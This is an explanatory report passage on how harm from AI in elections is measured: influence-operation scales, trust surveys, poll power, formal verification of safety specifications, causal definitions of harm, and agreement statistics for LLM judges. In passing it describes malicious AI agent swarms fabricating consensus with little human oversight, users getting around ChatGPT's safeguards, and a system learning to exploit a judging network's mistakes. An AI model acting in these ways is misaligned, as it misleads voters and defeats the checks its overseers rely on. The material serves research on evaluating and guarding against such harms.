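| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | A claim about Google that Russian state media promoted and Donald Trump repeated |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose chair resigned |

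Two investigators with the same evidence should usually choose the same category, and they can do so within days. But the categories measure opportunities for harm rather than harm done. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to feel free to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category 6, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. That rating makes sense for an investigator who learns of the rallies the day before, but not for a historian estimating the damage.

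The numbers are also only ranks, so a Category 4 operation isn't twice as harmful as a Category 2 one, and an average category has no clear meaning. Operations with very different audiences can share a rank. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI placed in Category 4 in October 2026 got its articles into small- to medium-size outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The World Cup story reached the same category through Reuters. Even hostile coverage can count as a breakout, so a newspaper may raise an operation's category by exposing it.

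*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations seeking a mass audience but not those that build relationships. If a chatbot changed the votes of several thousand people in private conversations on one platform, and nobody repeated what it had told them, the operation would stay in Category 1. Anthropic made a similar criticism in 2025, after finding operators using fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Researchers haven't settled on an alternative, or even a vocabulary. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several methods that describe impact as "effect", "degree" or "effectiveness".

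### Trust surveys and expert ratings

A trust survey puts the same question to a new random sample every few months, such as "How confident are you that officials counted the votes accurately?" The national average can hide important changes among each party's voters. Suppose two parties have equal support, and 90 per cent of the winner's voters trust the count but only 50 per cent of the loser's do. The average is 70 per cent. If the other party wins the next election and the two levels of trust swap, the average is still 70 per cent, although trust has changed by 40 points in each group.

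Falling trust isn't always a harm. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, list growing scepticism towards unverified content as one trend that might limit the damage. Someone who tells a pollster "I don't trust political videos any more" could be showing the harmful doubt or the useful scepticism. Concern about AI is also a poor guide to who is using it. In the University of California San Diego poll on the midterms, 66 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats were concerned about the impact of deepfakes, according to the public broadcaster KPBS, even though most AI-generated ads supported Republicans.

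Specialists can also rate the country as a whole. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, has more than 4,200 country experts. About five of them independently rate each country in each year on questions that nobody can answer by looking up a figure. For example, they rate citizens' freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (it never does).

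Experts can agree about a country and still give it different ratings, because one person's "somewhat respected" may be another's "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how V-Dem corrects for this. The model assumes that a country has a true but unobservable level, z, and that each expert perceives it with some error. The expert then picks the category that the perceived level falls into. The chance that an expert chooses category k is

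Pr(k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

Here τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the lower and upper limits of category k in that expert's mind, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors, in this case normal.

Suppose a country's true level is 1.0 and two experts each have a σ of 0.5. Both set the upper limit of "mostly respected" at 2.0, but the lenient expert sets the lower limit at 0.8 and the strict one at 1.2. The lenient expert has a 63 per cent chance of answering "mostly respected", and the strict one has a 32 per cent chance. A simple average would treat a difference between their answers as information about the country, whereas V-Dem's model can attribute it to their standards. The model also gives less weight to experts who make large errors.

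Low ratings can come from strict experts or from bad government. To tell which, the model needs some experts to rate more than one country, but most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If all five experts on a country happen to be strict, their ratings will look much like ratings of a worse-governed country.

Sudden changes are also hard to score. Pemstein and colleagues tried a version of their model in which each year's score depended partly on the previous year's. They rejected it because Germany's high post-war ratings pulled up its political-killings scores for the years of the Holocaust, even though every expert had placed those years in the lowest category. A warning system with the same flaw would understate a sudden collapse, when people would most need the warning. The current model has a related weakness. Experts often rate a stable period as a block, so a mistake about one year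 may be repeated across the whole period.

V-Dem publishes confidence intervals for its scores and treats a difference between two scores as more than measurement error when their intervals don't overlap. Such a difference can show that a country has become less democratic, but not why. A coup, a new press law and an AI-run influence campaign could all lower the same score.

### A decisive effect that a poll would miss

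A small sum shows how an operation could decide an election without leaving a trace in the polls. In an invented electorate of 5 million, where everyone votes, 4 per cent see an operation's messages and 3 per cent of those people switch sides:

- 5,000,000 × 0.04 = 200,000 people see the messages
- 200,000 × 0.03 = 6,000 voters switch
- 6,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.12 per cent of the electorate

Each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between them changes by 12,000 votes. The operation would reverse the result if the candidate it supports would otherwise have lost by fewer than 12,000 votes.

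Now suppose researchers look for the shift with a single poll. When support is near 50 per cent, a poll of n people has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For the shift to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for calling a result real,

2 × 0.5/√n = 0.0012, so n = (1/0.0012)² ≈ 694,000

The researchers would need to interview about 700,000 people, or about 610,000 after adjusting for how large a share of the electorate that is. In a typical poll of 1,000 people, two standard errors come to 3.2 points, which is 26 times the size of the shift.

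Even 700,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the researchers know exactly how much support each candidate would have had without the operation. If they had to estimate that from an earlier poll, they would need about 1.4 million people in each poll. They would also have to assume that nothing else changed between the two polls, which is unrealistic during an election campaign.

The effect is much easier to find among the people who saw the messages, because 3 per cent of them switched. If researchers could decide at random who saw the messages, about 2,200 people in each group would be enough. But operators choose their audiences, often people who were already wavering, so researchers who later compared people who saw the messages with people who didn't could mistake a difference in audience for an effect. Platforms hold records that would help researchers separate the two. In Science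 Feedback's study, only one of six platforms, LinkedIn, supplied even the random sample of public posts the researchers requested.

Anyone who reports "no detectable effect" should also report the smallest effect they could have detected. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. That makes a large effect unlikely, but ruling out a shift of 0.12 points would take an enormous study. People should also be suspicious of confident alarms, because no ordinary poll could refute a claim that an operation had moved 6,000 votes.

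### Multiplying severity by likelihood

When analysts can't observe the damage, they can try to estimate it in advance. Safety engineers commonly score a risk by multiplying an outcome's severity by its likelihood, and Yu and colleagues recommend that AI safety benchmarks do the same. In one illustration, they converted test failure rates into expected financial losses and estimated a medium-sized platform's annual liability at around $10,000 under typical assumptions. A platform can compare that figure with the cost of a better filter, which it can't do with a failure rate alone.

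For an election, both numbers are mostly guesses. In the example above, suppose analysts think that without the operation the result could be anything from a 10-point win to a 10-point loss for its candidate, with every margin equally likely. The operation reverses the result only if its candidate would have lost by less than 0.24 points, which has a likelihood of 0.24/20, or 1.2 per cent. If only 0.4 per cent of voters see the messages and only 0.3 per cent of those switch, the likelihood falls to 0.012 per cent. Before the election, it may be impossible to tell which pair of assumptions is closer to the truth.

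Severity is no easier to estimate. One analyst may think that the wrong candidate winning would do about as much damage as a mild recession, while another thinks that candidate would abolish elections. If their severity scores differ by a factor of 1,000 and their likelihood estimates by a factor of 100, the products can differ by a factor of 100,000, which a single published score would not show.

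Organisations sometimes rate a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings, which can put risks in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But if each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase, the first risk is ten times larger than the second. Yu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark builders to explain whether their severity levels are equal steps, multiples or thresholds for catastrophe.

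The multiplication is still useful if analysts show their ranges, because they can then see which guess matters most and whether anyone could improve it. In the election example, a platform could check how many people saw the messages. This would remove a tenfold uncertainty, though it wouldn't help estimate the value of democracy.

### Has AI changed an election?

Several reviews of the 2024 elections found little sign that generative AI had changed the outcomes. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated its influence. They argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, and that campaigns struggle to reach voters who have so much else to read and watch. They also argue that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI.

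The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In the best-known American incident, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, called such incidents significant but said they didn't seem to have decided any election, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*.

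These reviews are good evidence against the predictions of an AI-driven catastrophe in 2024. They are much weaker evidence against small effects, which could still decide a close race, and they cover a year when campaigns had barely begun to use the technology. Tracked spending on AI-generated ads in the United States was about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified 164 such ads by early September 2026. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported final spending of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

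But spending is a poor proxy for influence. The Wesleyan Media Project counts ads "generated or enhanced" with AI, and campaigns might have bought much of the same airtime anyway for ordinary ads. The total is also probably too low, because AI-generated material is hard to recognise. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

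No one measured the effect of the 2026 ads either. NHPR reported in a headline that they "didn't sway voters", but the article relies on the opinions of strategists and voters. One voter in Dallas remembered only that an ad had seemed obviously fake. His account suggests that the ad was weak, but people don't always know what has influenced them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of indicator:

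| Indicator | Reading | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Election outcomes | Reviews found no significant effect in 2024 | Shifts too small to detect |
| Spending on AI-generated ads | From $50,000 in the 2024 cycle to $187 million in 2026 | Whether the ads worked |
| AI share of misinformation on TikTok | 24% in October 2025 | Whether viewers believed it |
| Breakout Scale | Category 5 for Russia's fake research centre | Whether it changed any decision |
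| Public concern about deepfakes | 61% of Americans after the midterms | Whether their concern was justified |

All five readings can be correct. Someone who cites the first to show that AI is harmless and someone who cites the second to show that it is dangerous are describing different things, so more data on either wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Schroeder and colleagues warn of a threat that none of these indicators was built to measure, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They mainly fear that swarms will fabricate consensus. People often adjust their opinions to what they think others believe, so thousands of apparently independent voices could shift opinion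 without a convincing argument. At the extreme, they say, a swarm that spreads doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make people willing to accept a postponed election.

They present these harms as conditional, and the evidence so far is mostly about the components. In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run operations together first. They deliberately define a swarm separately from the damage it might do, so researchers could count swarms before they can measure any effect on democracy.

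A thousand artificial agents would still have to compete for the attention of the same busy voters, which is a strong reason to doubt that they would change many votes. They could more easily create a false picture of public opinion, because they could do so by misleading a few influential people. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, only 36 per cent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these users include many journalists, officials and politicians, who may mistake a fabricated consensus online for national opinion and pass it on through radio and conversation. A sample of social media posts would miss most of this spread.

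Exposing a swarm could also make some indicators worse. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that much of what they read is artificial may stop trusting genuine speech too. A survey would then show lower trust after a successful investigation, and couldn't separate the swarm's effect from the effect of the news about it.

Surveys could test the central claim more directly by asking people what they think about an issue and what share of their fellow citizens they think agree with them. The difference between actual and perceived support would measure false consensus. If swarms work as Schroeder and colleagues fear, that difference should grow on the issues the swarms target, perhaps well before any votes change.

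## Can harm be written as a formal rule that a machine verifies?

Surveys, platform samples and expert ratings can reveal damage only once it has begun. Some computer scientists want machines to rule out harm beforehand, much as engineers prove that an aircraft's controller will keep it within safe limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

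- The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that checks the system against the specification, using the world model's predictions. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For a chatbot that answers voters' questions, the world model would predict what people do after reading an answer. The specification might require that an answer have less than a one-in-a-million chance of keeping an eligible voter from voting. The verifier would have to show that the chatbot meets this limit before anyone uses it, or check each answer before it is sent.

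Ordinary tests can't give that assurance. Even Anthropic's perfect result on 300 harmful election prompts didn't rule out failures, and it applied only to prompts like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked, not by how easy it is to write. All the examples in the table except Llama Guard are invented.

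| Level | Specification | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences | A panel reads sample answers and rejects any that seem harmful |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | Llama Guard's elections category |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a limited property | Every polling address in an answer must match the official register |
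| 4 | Logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to the world | "Never send a misleading message to an eligible voter", where a network decides what is misleading |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | A definition of "misleading" built from audited sub-rules |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of harm to voters |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Nobody has one |

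Most of today's harm classifiers belong at level 2. Meta defined Llama Guard's elections category in writing, but a neural network's output determines which content fits the definition. An LLM judge with a rubric works the same way. Crowdworkers who rely on their own sense of what a stereotype is are closer to level 1.

Some tests use part of the level 4 design. MASK combines an LLM judge with a fixed rule in ordinary code, and Wallach and colleagues' formula for demeaning language could be combined with a trained classifier in the same way. But both rules apply only to text. Without a world model, a verifier can check how outputs relate to inputs, but not the outputs' effects.

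Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A standard set of prompts, such as Anthropic's 600, is at level 2. DisElect, which fills templates with different towns and claims, comes close to level 3. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can put an upper limit on either the share of cases left unchecked or the probability of failure.

### A false message and a missed vote

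To prove that a system won't harm voters, somebody has to define harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from the definition that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, published two years earlier. (Halpern is an author of both papers.)

The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that determine what would happen if one of them changed. Each outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for the person concerned. The model also includes a default utility, d, which represents how well off the person could expect to be. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

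- H1: The actual outcome has a lower utility than d.
- H2: The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off (condition H3). A self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a more serious crash may harm its passenger without strictly harming him.

Beckers and colleagues also define "caused", using three conditions. The event and the outcome must both have happened (AC1). If the alternative had happened instead, the better outcome would have followed, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values (AC2). The event must have no unnecessary parts (AC3).

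Suppose a voter plans to vote after work. A false message sends her to the wrong building, and the right one closes before she finds it. Let M be 1 if the sender sends the message and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if the voter votes and 0 otherwise. For this voter, V = 1 − M. Her utility equals V, and d is 1 because an eligible voter can expect to be able to vote.

- H1 holds because her actual utility is 0, which is less than 1.
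- AC1 holds because M = 1 and V = 0 both happened.
- AC2 holds because changing M to 0 makes V equal 1.
- AC3 holds because the event is a single message.
- H2 therefore holds, since the message caused an outcome worth 0 rather than one worth 1.
- H3 holds because she would have been better off without the message.

The message strictly harmed her.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula that produces a quantity instead of a yes or no. It compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

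h = Σ P(Yā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the actual action, ā is the default action, x is the context and y is the actual outcome. Yā is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and the sum covers each of its possible values y′. U is the person's utility. The "max" means only outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm.

In the voter's case, a is sending the message and ā is not sending it. The only better outcome is that she votes, so h is the probability that she would have voted without the message, given that she received it and didn't vote. For example, h is 1 if she would certainly have voted and 0.6 if there is a 60 per cent chance that she would have.

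Even a perfect experiment may not reveal this probability. Suppose a randomised trial found that the message lowered turnout from 70 to 60 per cent. The table gives two explanations that fit this result equally well.

| | Message only deters people | Message also angers some people into voting |
|---|---|---|
| Would have voted, but don't | 10% | 15% |
| Would not have voted, but do | 0% | 5% |
| Fall in turnout | 10 points | 10 points |
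| Average harm per recipient | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a recipient who didn't vote would otherwise have voted | 25% | 37.5% |

In principle, the share of people deterred could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, although few people are likely to vote because of a false address. The trial therefore sets a minimum for the harm but doesn't determine its exact size.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two medical treatments that both have an 80 per cent survival rate. The first never kills anyone who would have survived untreated, while the second kills one such patient for every ten people treated. A system that scored only survival would rate the two treatments as equally good.

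They also prove a more general result about objectives that score only actions, circumstances and outcomes, without comparing them with what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, the environment can change so that a needlessly harmful action scores best, even if developers retrain the system afterwards. The proof assumes that the person's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes. The result applies to the scores in earlier sections when developers use them as training objectives, because a count of false statements or manipulative cues includes no such comparison.

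### When the voter would have stayed at home anyway

If the voter never intended to vote, she wouldn't have voted even without the message, so H2 fails and h is 0. The sender tried to deceive her, but that is a process harm, which neither calculation includes.

Suppose she did intend to vote, but her car would have broken down on the way to the correct polling place. The message sent her in another direction, so the breakdown never happened. Under AC2, Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that her car did not break down. In that case, she would have voted without the message, so the message harmed her. They give the example of a man who is harmed by a fatal heart attack even though a cannonball would have killed him just afterward.

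The basic formula from Richens and colleagues gives h = 0 for the voter because she would have missed the vote either way. They handle such cases with a second version that counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. If an analyst leaves out the path from the message to the breakdown, h becomes 1.

Each group objects that the other's method gives the analyst too much freedom. Beckers and colleagues think that choosing paths lets an analyst tailor the result. Richens and colleagues respond with a case in which an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. If an analyst holds the second sniper's inaction fixed, the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and therefore as a harm, even though the officer couldn't have saved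 the soldier.

An investigator would have trouble telling the voter's two situations apart, because in both she received a false message and didn't vote. A verifier would have to tell them apart before the message was sent, which would require a world model detailed enough to include her plans and her car.

### When two messages each suffice

Suppose two senders each send the voter a false message, and either would be enough to stop her from voting. She votes (V = 1) only if neither message is sent (M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 0). Changing only one of M₁ and M₂ to 0 leaves the other message in place, so V remains 0. Neither message alone harms her under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

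Changing both to 0 lets her vote, so the pair of messages satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither message alone satisfies AC2. The two messages together therefore harm her. The formula from Richens and colleagues likewise gives 0 for each message and 1 for the pair, if the analyst treats the pair as one action.

If a filter applied either definition to each message separately, with the other already on its way, it would let both through. It would also pass all of a thousand messages if any one of them were enough on its own. A developer can avoid this by applying the rule to everything its system sends together, but it can't include messages from another company's system.

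The order in which she reads the messages also matters. If the first one settled where she would go, the case resembles the breakdown, and Beckers and colleagues' definition would attribute the harm to that message.

### When people dispute the default

Suppose the false message is a chatbot's answer. The polling place moved last week, and the chatbot gives the voter the old address. She says that if it had not answered, she would have checked her polling card and voted. The company replies that any chatbot with the same information would have given the same answer.

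In the formula from Richens and colleagues, the voter's default action is silence, which makes h equal 1. The company's default is the usual answer, which is also the actual action, so h equals 0. Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of default can make a real harm count as no harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the standard prescription is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues avoid that conclusion in a similar case by choosing no treatment as the default, but their definition still leaves the choice of default to whoever applies it.

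A default utility avoids this problem because it depends on what the voter could expect rather than on what the company usually does. But people can also dispute what she could expect. Suppose the chatbot refuses to answer, and she misses the vote because she doesn't have the address. If she was entitled to an answer, d is 1 and the refusal harmed her; otherwise, d is 0 and the chatbot only failed to help.

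Beckers and colleagues compare this with a customer who leaves no tip. That may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them. They regard this flexibility as a strength, and it is one for describing disagreements. But before a verifier can run, somebody has to settle the disagreement and enter a value for d.

Both calculations also concern harm to one person. Beckers and colleagues warn that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, isn't always appropriate. If false messages keep 6,000 supporters of one candidate from voting and that candidate loses by 5,000 votes, adding up the 6,000 missed votes doesn't account for the changed election result.

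### Can anyone write such a rule for a social harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that turning the definition of harm into a specification for a complex world is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". They consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice proves harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. For elections, that model would have to predict which voters read a message, believe it and act on it.

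A simpler rule would forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Researchers who study lying don't yet have one.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible reactions instead of one prediction, and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This works if the set is small, but some voter might misread even a correct polling place address. Including her reaction in the set means that no answer containing an address can pass, while leaving it out means that the guarantee doesn't cover her.

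They also propose including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that passes verification will meet its specification over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each answer to a voter is one step, and the model is wrong about at most one voter in a thousand. Over 1,000 answers, the guarantee is

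(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The guarantee falls to 37 per cent even though the proof is correct. The true probability may be higher, since some errors in the model won't lead to harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. Raising the guarantee to 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. A model of voters seems far from that accurate, because the effects in the persuasion experiments varied with the subject, the country and the AI's instructions.

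Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and the public can challenge a written assumption more easily than one hidden in training data. They also argue that the AI systems people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker for disinformation, because someone can send a million false messages without knowing which voters will believe them, while a verifier would need a good estimate of how many will.

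A better world model wouldn't settle borderline cases, because they depend on how harm is defined. The accurate but misleading post about rejected postal ballots is harmful under some reasonable definitions and harmless under others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and ideally deciding acceptable risks through public deliberation. If a verifier requires a post to satisfy every specification, one strict definition is enough to block it. If it uses a weighted average, somebody has to choose the weights. Either choice affects which political speech the system allows.

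A formal rule that uses a learned concept is subject to the same errors as a classifier. A verifier might prove that a chatbot never sends anything that a neural network labels as misleading. If the network recognises only 80 per cent of misleading messages, the proof is valid, but the chatbot can still send the other 20 per cent. Developers therefore have to test the network against human judgement, as they would any other classifier. A system optimised to satisfy the rule may also learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

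One way to avoid defining harm is to write a conservative specification, a rule that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the rule that polling addresses must match the official register prevents wrong addresses, as long as the register is up to date. Software can check this rule exactly without predicting what voters will do. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples from other fields, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These rules can be very useful, but they cover only part of the harm. A chatbot could give every address correctly and still tell voters that their ballots won't count.

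Another approach is to write the rule for a whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can't formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but they can define a collision. This helps with cars because the final event is easier to define than the steps leading to it. With election disinformation, the final event may be a loss of trust, which is harder to define than a wrong polling place address.

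### A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

A system could also estimate the probability of harm without proving that harm won't occur. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the proposal, favours a guardrail that would block an action if this estimate was too high. Dalrymple and colleagues outline his approach, in which a neural network would learn which theories about the world fit the data and how probable each one is, instead of relying on a single theory.

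The next table uses invented figures for a message containing an unconfirmed polling address.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Voters check the address elsewhere | 90% | 0.1% |
| A few voters rely on the message | 9% | 5% |
| Most voters rely on the message | 1% | 90% |

The estimated probability of harm is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.014

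If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the message. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate 0.1 per cent and allow it. But more than half of the guardrail's estimate comes from the least likely theory. If the network gave that theory a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and added the difference to the first theory, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 per cent and the guardrail would allow the message.

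Unlike Llama Guard's score, which is the probability of a verdict, the guardrail's estimate is the probability of an event in the world. Evaluators can therefore, in principle, check whether about 1 per cent of the messages with an estimate of 1 per cent turn out to be harmful. For many election harms, however, nobody can observe the outcome well enough to make that check. Developers also still have to define the harm.

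Computing the exact probability of every theory is usually impractical, so the network has to approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power and training. But on their scale, a method whose accuracy is guaranteed only in the long run reaches level 6 or 7. For it to reach level 8, developers would also need to know how much it had left unchecked when it stopped.

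### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has backed research on such guarantees with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple launched the programme. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

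The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a competition for a team to develop the machine-learning part because it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, since it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems controlled by software.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due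 to end in late 2027.

Its other possible applications include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, but not elections or persuasion. ARIA didn't give the difficulty of specifying social harms as a reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that social harms can't be specified. But because of it, the programme's results will provide little evidence either way. A rule such as "this program never reads another user's files" leaves much less room for dispute than a rule against misleading voters.

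One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the system did nothing. In the formula from Richens and colleagues, doing nothing would be the default action ā. If doing nothing means not answering, a chatbot's refusal to tell a voter where to vote could never count as harm, even if she missed the election as a result.

Ammann also notes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, people will mainly need to scrutinise the specifications and the assumptions behind them. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, that study how to align specifications with social values. Ammann wants the people affected by a specification to help decide which risks are acceptable, and is interested in bargaining methods for combining their preferences when they disagree.

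## How is a harm score validated against human judgement?

Whether a harm score feeds a filter, a benchmark or a formal verifier, it usually comes from a classifier or an LLM judge. To find out whether that instrument scores items as people would, evaluators have people score some of the same items. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of items, such as 500 chatbot replies about voting.
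2. Write guidelines that define the harm and give examples and counterexamples.
3. Have at least two people rate each item without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's.
4. Combine their ratings into a gold label, the single human answer per item that evaluators treat as correct. They may take the majority verdict or ask an expert to settle disagreements.
5. Run the judge on the same items and compare its verdicts with the gold labels.

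A random sample of replies may contain too few harmful ones to test a judge. If one reply in a thousand gives false voting information, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such reply. Evaluators therefore often add replies that a judge has already flagged, but a sample made up only of flagged replies can't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. Evaluators can also overstate a judge's accuracy by dropping from the gold labels any items on which people disagree, because those items probably include many of the judge's errors.

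### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose the gold labels mark 8 of 100 messages as election disinformation. The judge also flags 8, but only 3 messages are on both lists.

| | People flag | People don't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 3 | 5 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 5 | 87 |

The judge matched the human labels on 90 per cent of the 100 messages (3 harmful and 87 harmless). But it missed 5 of the 8 harmful messages, and 5 of its 8 flags were wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would have had 92 per cent agreement.

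Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

"By chance" means that each rater flags as many items as before but picks them at random. In the example:

- Both flag an item: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064
- Neither flags it: 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464
- pₑ = 0.0064 + 0.8464 = 0.8528
- κ = (0.90 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.32

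A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that never flags anything would get 0. If people and the judge each flagged 50 of 100 messages, and 45 of those were the same, agreement would be 90 per cent but kappa would be 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it can handle missing ratings and graded scales:

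α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and reassigned at random. Here Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.148, so alpha is also 0.32. The cut-offs for interpreting these scores are only conventions. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. On a common scale for kappa, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

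*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The study tested chatbots acting as mental health counsellors and used an LLM judge to decide whether a conversation was harmful. Two experts independently labelled 100 dialogues. Once the dialogues an expert was neutral about were excluded, the judge agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 per cent of the rest, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

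In this case harm was the common label. The published precision and recall imply these counts for one of the experts:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The judge agreed with this expert on only four of the nine dialogues the expert considered harmless. Its overall agreement with the expert was 87 per cent, but it would have been 90 per cent if the judge had called every dialogue harmful.

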